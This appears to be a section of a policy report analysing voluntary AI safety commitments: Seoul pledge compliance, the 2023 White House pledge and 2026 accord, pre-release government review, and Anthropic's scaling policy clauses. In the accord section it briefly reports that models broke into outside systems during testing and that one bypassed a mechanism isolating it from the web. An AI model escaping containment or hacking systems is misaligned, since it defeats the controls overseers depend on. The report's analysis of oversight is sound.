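Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these steps by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The pledge lets each company choose its own thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them. It provides no inspector or penalty. Signatories may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

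The definition of a frontier model creates another gap. The duties apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this would exempt a model as far behind as Falcon 2, and perhaps GLM-5.2. TII could therefore argue that the pledge covers none of its models. But the British announcement said that each company would publish a framework. It made no exception for companies that were behind, and several signatories were far behind when they signed.

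### Who kept the promise

Zhang and colleagues find that eight of the 20 signatories have not published the framework they promised, including all three Chinese ones. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the companies:

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only (2) | IBM, Samsung |
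| Nothing published (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII, Zhipu |

This count dates from December 2025. The Future of Life Institute checked again for its 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June, and found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework 16 months after the Paris deadline. Z.ai, which was in the frontier group at the time, confirmed in its survey response that it had none.

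Three of the companies that published nothing had left the race or were leaving it. Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed. 01.AI gave up training very large models by early 2025, and TII turned to small ones. Their failure to publish does little harm to safety. MiniMax is a more serious case because it still builds general-purpose models, although its best score, 147.76 in June 2026, was too low to place it in the frontier group.

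Only eight signatories were in the frontier group at any time between the summit and August 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Microsoft and Z.ai. Six of these eight have published a framework, compared with six of the other 12, so compliance is higher among the developers that matter most than among signatories overall. The two that have not published one, Mistral and Z.ai, are the only ones of the eight from outside the United States.

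State backing does not predict which developers complied with the Seoul commitments. G42 and TII are both in Abu Dhabi and close to its government, but only G42 published a framework. G42 had a commercial reason to reassure Americans, since it depends on American chips and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in it.

A published framework also may not contain what the company promised. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and found their commitments vague. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would score 54%, three times the median.

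Google and Meta have since weakened the promise to stop, the strictest duty they accepted at Seoul. Google DeepMind said in its first framework that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if it lacked the necessary safeguards. The second version said only that its response might involve a halt, and the Future of Life Institute finds no commitment to halt in versions 3.0 and 3.1. In its 2026 framework, Meta replaced "Stop", its response to the most dangerous capabilities, with "Develop with Mitigations". Both companies still count as compliant because they have published frameworks.

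### Coverage of the frontier group

The next table applies the pledge to the frontier group on 15 August of each year. The last column uses a 12-month limit on lag instead of seven months.

| Year | Group members | Signatories | Coverage | Members with a published framework | Coverage at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 3 (60%) | 100% |
| 2025 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 3 (60%) | 70% |
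| 2026 | 8 | 5 | 63% | 5 (63%) | 60% |

Coverage fell because three Chinese developers that had never signed the commitments entered the group: Alibaba by 2025, then Moonshot and DeepSeek in 2026. No signatory withdrew. The share of group members with a published framework hardly changed, because Meta and xAI wrote theirs over the same period. xAI's final version appeared five days after the date used for 2025, and counting its earlier draft would raise that year's figure to 80%.

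Coverage was 83% (five of six members) on 10 July 2026 and 100% two days later, when only OpenAI and Anthropic were left in the group. The August 2026 figure also depends on GLM-5.3's score. If GLM-5.3 scored three points more than GLM-5.2, Z.ai was back in the group, which would raise coverage to 67% (six of nine) but lower the share of members with a framework to 56%.

Every developer that has led the index since the summit has been a signatory to the Seoul commitments. However, most of the developers that have not signed release their model weights, which nobody can withdraw afterward.

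### The pledge and the home government

Under the Seoul commitments, companies should set their thresholds with input from their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered, and give those governments details too sensitive to publish. Z.ai's home government is the Chinese government. Britain and South Korea, which announced the commitments, have no authority over the company.

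China's own rules have legal force. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before publicly launching generative AI that can influence opinion or mobilise people. They must also register these models. Zhang and colleagues explain that the provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 describes 31 kinds of risk, in areas such as content, commercial fairness and reliability, in enough detail for officials to test models against it.

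Chinese policy recognises catastrophic dangers mainly in documents that don't bind developers:

- *The AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre updated in September 2025, lists biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control among the risks.
- *The National Emergency Response Plan* of February 2025 puts AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.
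- *Emergency guidelines for generative AI* sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend real-time monitoring of what users ask and models answer.

The voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is closest to what the companies promised at Seoul. Developers following it would forecast a model's capabilities before training and test them before release. They would add protections and oversight as the model approached a yellow line, and crossing a red line could stop further development or release. One red line for biology is a model making it easier to obtain and spread harmful agents. Few Chinese developers publish anything comparable. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk tests.

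Z.ai's record suggests that it is more responsive to its government than to the pledge. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had held a live emergency drill, could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had a 24-hour line to the relevant government agencies. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these answers. The institute's reviewers credited Z.ai's emergency arrangements but criticised it for leaving extreme risks to the government, which they called "complete passivity". Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is the only leader of the nine graded companies to have signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but a willingness to sign statements is evidently no guide to whether the company will publish a framework.

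Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while selected security partners tested the model, a step that resembles the Seoul procedure. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests. CAISI's tests had shown the need for these safeguards a month earlier, when GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exercises on building software attacks.

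*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the release of the model's weights by two weeks. Z.ai lost control of the model once it released them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of cyberattacks. Z.ai had also published no threshold that would have obliged it to keep the weights private if the tests had gone badly. The delay is evidence that a state-backed Chinese developer will sometimes hold back a model, but it doesn't show whether the reason was the Seoul pledge, the government or fear of bad publicity.

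Beijing can act quickly when it sees a threat. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. A Chinese developer would have to take a similar order about dangerous capabilities more seriously than a promise made in Seoul.

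China is also building its own international institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up its World AI Cooperation Organization, Tanner and colleagues report. Chinese developers may start making their international promises there instead of at summits that Western governments organise.

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make safety frameworks compulsory for frontier developers. Such a rule would apply to Z.ai, which hasn't kept its Seoul commitment, and to Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which never made one. If it had been in force in August 2026, every member of the frontier group would have had either a published framework or a legal duty to write one.

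## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The White House has twice collected safety promises from AI companies without a law to back them. President Joe Biden's administration announced the first set on 21 July 2023, ten months before the Seoul commitments. President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the second, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

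### Who signed

Seven companies initially made the 2023 pledges. Eight more joined that September, according to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

| Companies | 2023 pledge | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | July 2023 | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | July 2023 | Attended, did not sign |
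| Inflection | July 2023 | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Signed |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | Did not sign |
| Apple | July 2024 | Did not sign |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Did not sign | Signed |

SpaceX is the only company in the accord that had not signed the earlier pledge. Its AI business, xAI, launched in the same month that Biden's officials announced their first list. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House now lists SpaceX. If the parent company is the signatory, the promise doesn't depend on whether SpaceX keeps xAI's older policies.

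*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text. Neither company was in the frontier group in August 2026, so their refusal does not lower the accord's coverage, but it would if either company caught up.

### What became of Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. The company made a chatbot called Pi and raised $1.3 billion a few weeks before it signed the pledge. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it described as close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff to run a new consumer AI division. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models.

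Inflection still exists, but it turned to selling AI tools to businesses. On the pledge's first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep it. Only Inflection didn't reply, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of the 2023 pledge.

Suleyman's team remained under the 2023 pledge only because Microsoft had signed it too. If a company that had not signed had hired the team, the pledge would no longer have covered their work, even though no one had broken a promise. Microsoft did not sign the 2026 accord, so that accord does not cover the team.

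### Which models the 2023 promises cover

The signatories made eight promises. They would attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) and let outsiders do the same, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, and reward people who report weaknesses. They would also label AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The promises last until regulations on the same issues take effect. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but not these commitments.

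The July 2023 promises apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text names GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan among the models a new one must surpass. In September the White House changed the comparison, so that a model was covered if it was more powerful than the best one its own developer had produced so far.

The word "current" in the July text could mean as of July 2023 or as of the day of each release. Under the first reading, a model is in scope if it beats GPT-4, while under the second, the threshold rises whenever a new model takes the lead. The table applies both readings, and the September wording, to six releases by signatories, using Epoch AI's scores.

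| Release | ECI | Beats GPT-4 | Beats that day's leader | Beats the company's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 126.51 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 128.97 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon Nova Pro, December 2024 | 123.85 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 133.03 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 152.56 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 161.06 | Yes | No | No |

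The last entry for Nova Pro assumes that it was better than Titan.

If the bar rises with the frontier, the July text covers only models that take first place. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft have never had such a model, so four of the seven original signatories would never have had to test a language model. A company could come within a point of the leader, as Meta did with Llama 3.1-405B, and still have no obligations under the text. A bar fixed at GPT-4 avoids this problem but becomes less useful each year, as cheap models that pose little danger pass it.

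The September wording works better when a company that is behind is catching up, because each step towards the frontier is also a new best for that company. For example, it covers Muse Spark, even though that model was well behind the leader. It also covers modest improvements by companies far behind, which means extra testing for them but does no harm to safety.

However, the wording misses a strong model that ranks just below the company's best. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.65 points less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so it is excluded, although only OpenAI and Anthropic had released anything as capable. Unreleased models create a similar gap, because the text refers to the best model a company has "produced". Read literally, the text would not have covered a Claude model weaker than the then unreleased Mythos Preview, even if the weaker model was the best available to the public.

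### Whether the companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for public documents showing that each of the 16 companies met each indicator by 31 December 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs as yes or no. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

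The average score was 53%. The six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored highest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practice and lets its members privately share information about risks.

| Signed | Companies and scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
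| July 2023, Forum members | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
| July 2023, not a member | Inflection 37% | 37% |
| September 2023 | Eight companies, from 37% (Adobe, Stability AI) to 53% (IBM) | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Earlier signatories scored higher than later ones, and Forum members scored higher than non-members. These are nearly the same finding, because the original signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored like the later group, which may mean that signing early made little difference by itself. But Inflection had lost most of its staff nine months before the cut-off date, so its score is weak evidence of this.

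Extra time can't explain much of the difference. The first group had about 17 months to act before the study's cut-off and the September group had more than 15. Forum membership itself accounts for about three points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members, because all six members met the indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, compared with one of the other ten companies.

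A better explanation, which Wang and colleagues favour, is that the promises suited the first group's business. Those companies trained large models, while several later signatories built few or none and so had little to red-team. The first group also included some of the richest companies in the industry, which could afford staff to test models and write up the results.

Relying on public documents probably widened the gap. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score zero on them. Most of the scores are better read as measures of how much each company documented publicly. Some scoring decisions narrowed the gap. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

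Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has zero in one count and full marks in the other. Some disclosure about security is evidently possible, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three security indicators, though companies have good reason not to tell potential thieves how they guard their models.

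The scoring was also inconsistent about promises that didn't apply to a company. Companies with no image or audio models received full marks for labelling such content, which helped raise the average score for that promise to 92%, but companies that barely build models could get zero for securing model weights.

These scores can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because the study doesn't compare them with what the same companies did before signing. A company that already had a red team in 2022 gets the same credit as one that set up a team to keep its promise.

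### Coverage of the two pledges

The next table gives the share of the frontier group that had signed each pledge. The main measure uses a seven-month limit on lag, and the other columns show how much the result depends on that choice.

| Pledge and date | Within four months | Within seven months | Within twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pledge, August 2024 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
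| 2023 pledge, August 2025 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| 2023 pledge, August 2026 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 2026 accord, August 2026 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The 2023 pledge grew from seven signatories to 16, but its coverage of the frontier group fell. None of the nine companies that joined later was in the group on any of these dates. The four developers that entered the group by August 2026 (xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek) had not signed. Coverage would have fallen to 43% (three of seven) if Meta had not returned to the group in 2026.

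Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led since July 2023, and all three are signatories. For companies behind the leader, coverage depends heavily on the pledge's wording. Under the July text with a rising bar, the 2023 pledge would cover the best models of only two of the eight group members in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's and Meta's best models would not be covered because neither set a record on release.

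xAI is the only frontier developer in the 2026 accord that had not signed the 2023 pledge. The accord's five frontier members are the same five that signed at Seoul, so all of them had already made a safety promise to at least one government.

### What the 2026 accord requires

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote the first draft and circulated it before the lunch, according to reports by Semafor and Politico that Stan summarises. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape it. The main author was therefore one of the companies bound by the accord. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently broken into outside systems during testing, which gave the signatories reason to act.

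Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. The accord gave no dates for them. In early December 2026 the companies agreed on a timetable with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) sets out the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | Timetable |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
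| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of the measures are already normal practice at the six companies. Controls have not always been enough, however. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind one break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

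The accord may bring the most change to SpaceX and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no board power over releases at Meta. A safety team and an active board committee would be real changes there if they can delay a release. The reported terms put the committee in charge of overseeing the work and making sure problems are fixed, but they don't include the power to stop a launch.

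The 2026 accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, already saw enforcement as an open question. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

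Outsiders will be able to check a few of the December promises, such as whether a company has published its roadmap. The rest will be harder to judge because the auditor has no deadline for finishing, its reports go to the company's own board, and each company sets its own minimum standards. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges include public reports on what each company did, but the accord's known terms don't require them.

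Stronger rules could follow. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

### Government review before release

The White House agreed a separate voluntary arrangement with companies in August 2026, under which a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. It stems from an executive order of 2 June, much of which concerns the government's own computer security. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes 30- and 60-day deadlines for agencies to improve their defences. Some developers were already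 sharing models early. CAISI, the government's testing centre, announced access agreements with several of them on 5 May, according to the accounting firm EY.

An earlier draft of the order set the review at 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing that version after the industry objected. The difference is large compared with how long models stay in first place. Of the 16 leads from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, 14 lasted less than 90 days, but only three lasted less than 30. With a 90-day wait, a record-setting model would often have been overtaken before its release, unless its rivals waited too.

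The government does not plan to publish the framework. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be secret. Like "industry frontier" in 2023, "state-of-the-art" can be read strictly or loosely. It could cover only models that take the lead, or it could include models from all five American developers in the August frontier group.

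The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release. The exclusion may make little difference to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which would be unlikely to give unreleased models to American security officials anyway. It matters more for American developers of open models, whose numbers would grow if Congress adopted the House chairmen's proposal for an American open-weight programme.

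Smaller laboratories and open-weight developers object that officials discussed the framework with only a handful of large companies present. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Their concern is plausible, but they raised it before the review had had time to affect sales. Exclusion also has an advantage for them, since they can release models without waiting for a review. If a review had delayed the leading closed models by the full 30 days, Kimi K3's lag would have been about 3.4 months instead of 4.4.

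Critics also disagree about whether the review is really voluntary. Forlini (2026) notes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the order rules out a mandatory licence. But the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the government's role "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". Events in June support that view. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. So an American developer that declines a review knows officials can hold up its model in other ways.

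Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that secret, voluntary rules were no way to govern such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public. One possible justification for secrecy is that a published test for cyberattack skills could help a developer train its model to hide them. This is a reason to conceal the test questions, but a much weaker reason to conceal which kinds of model qualify.

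### Whether newcomers can join

In 2023 the White House added signatories in rounds. This process worked, but officials used it mainly to add large technology companies and suppliers of business software. To keep the pledge's coverage from falling, they would have needed a list of developers close to the frontier, updated every few months.

Any company could adopt the accord's four layers on its own. Zuckerberg described the accord as something "the whole industry could come to", but no procedure for adding signatories appears in press accounts. The terms are also easier for large companies to meet. A start-up would have to pay an auditor and find independent directors for a board committee, probably while still trying to train its first competitive model. Later dates for new signatories would help start-ups, but the December timetable applies only to the original six.

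The barrier to the review is different: a newcomer may not know whether its model qualifies. Developers of open-weight models are unsure whether they could submit one. The review also wouldn't affect a company such as Discovery Loop if it used its models only for its own research, since the 30 days come before a public release. The accord's controls also apply during training, so they would cover such a company if it signed.

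## Anthropic's scaling policy and duties that depend on competitors

All six signatories of the White House accord have also published safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first, and until 2026 Anthropic described it as a commitment to hold back models it could not make safe. Since February 2026, the policy's strictest duties have depended on how far ahead Anthropic is and how careful its competitors are. A change of leader or a new developer at the frontier can therefore change whether those duties apply.

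### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

Under the original policy, if a model gained a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). When announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

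The commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

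The policy has had nine versions, five of them in less than five months of 2026. These changes affected pausing, competitors or outside checks:

| Version | Effective | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Implied pause if safeguards fall behind; exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; broader exception for careless rivals |
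| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; three competitor clauses added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may still pause when no clause requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help with novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Its industry recommendation is stricter and says developers should make a strong argument that their models won't make attacks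 with such weapons significantly more likely. This would probably require security good enough to stop states from stealing model weights. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally".

Version 3.0 left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place but reversed the default for future ones. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic strengthens if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful.

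### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

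Anthropic (2026) also gives practical reasons for the rewrite:

- *Ambiguous tests.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- *Slow governments.* Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade officials to act, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
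- *Unattainable safeguards.* The think tank RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The argument about pace depends on who is leading. When Anthropic published version 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an Anthropic pause would not have changed who led. The argument is more relevant to a developer with a narrow lead. At the recent rate of progress, rivals make up a two-point lead in about seven weeks, so a leader that paused for longer would probably lose first place and delay the best available model by only seven weeks.

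The claim that a company loses its influence when it falls behind has weaker support. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, which it published before it had ever led the index. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that is behind can still have some influence by example, though less. Anthropic's point about research is stronger, since a company needs access to very capable models to study how they fail. Even so, Anthropic wrote in both February and July 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

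### The three competitor clauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" that sets out when rivals' conduct changes the company's duties. The appendix's three clauses have the same wording as in version 3.0. The short names in the table are for convenience.

| Clause | Trigger | Duty | Evidence Anthropic needs |
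|---|---|---|---|
| Lead clause | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | "Clear evidence" about competitors' future models |
| Matching clause | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | Reduce risk at least as much as those competitors, and delay as needed until it does | "Strong evidence" about every such competitor, then its own best efforts to compare safeguards |
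| Upleveling clause | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | "Strong evidence" that the competitor has put the safeguard in place |

Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

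Since July, a steady or slowing pace of progress has not counted toward the doubling threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. A company whose models did most of its research could therefore stay below the threshold if a chip shortage held back the overall pace. The lead and matching clauses would then not apply unless the models could also replace the research staff.

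Anthropic itself makes every judgement in the table. The policy doesn't name a person to apply these clauses, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, interprets the whole policy. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether each risk assessment is adequate. A decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already create. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees who can generally elect a majority of the board.

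In the appendix, Anthropic lists no sources of evidence and concedes that it will often lack enough information. The matching clause works only if competitors show their safety evidence to outsiders, and Anthropic itself withholds much of its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. If competitors do the same, Anthropic can rarely have strong evidence that their safeguards are adequate.

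The stricter duties therefore don't apply when Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals. If it can't tell whether a rival is close, the lead clause doesn't apply, and if it can't tell whether a rival is careful, the matching clause doesn't apply. Neither clause applies when a rival is close and clearly careless, which is the case that originally worried Anthropic. The text also doesn't define "soon", "significant lead" or "competitor".

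### The clauses in April, June and November 2026

| Date | Anthropic's position on the index | Highly capable model | Lead clause | Matching clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Behind OpenAI | None designated | Off | Off |
| 9 June | Ahead by 0.77 points | None designated | Off | Off |
| 9–10 November | Ahead by about five points | Unclear | Probably off | Unclear |
| About a week later | Roughly level with OpenAI | Unclear | Off | Unclear |

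The upleveling clause could have applied on any of these dates, because it depends neither on who leads nor on the highly capable threshold.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, version 3.1 of the policy was in force and Anthropic was behind on a public index. That position doesn't determine whether the lead clause applies, because the clause concerns all models a company has developed, including unreleased ones. Anthropic could have been ahead in private, since it had Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from the public for four months (Constantin, 2026, in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). The clause didn't apply because Anthropic had not designated any model as highly capable.

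Version 3.3 of the policy was in force in June, when Claude Fable 5 took first place with a lead over GPT-5.5 Pro that was well within the uncertainty of the scores. Even if Fable 5 had been highly capable, a lead that small could not be clear evidence that OpenAI was far from building an equivalent.

Anthropic may have been close to the threshold by then. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed it. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), figures in the unredacted report imply that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

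In November, Anthropic went from clearly ahead to level with its competitors. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy defines "highly capable" as a property of a model, so it is unclear whether any model counts as highly capable if Anthropic met the threshold through its pace of research. The lead clause also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models it refers to or when they will arrive.

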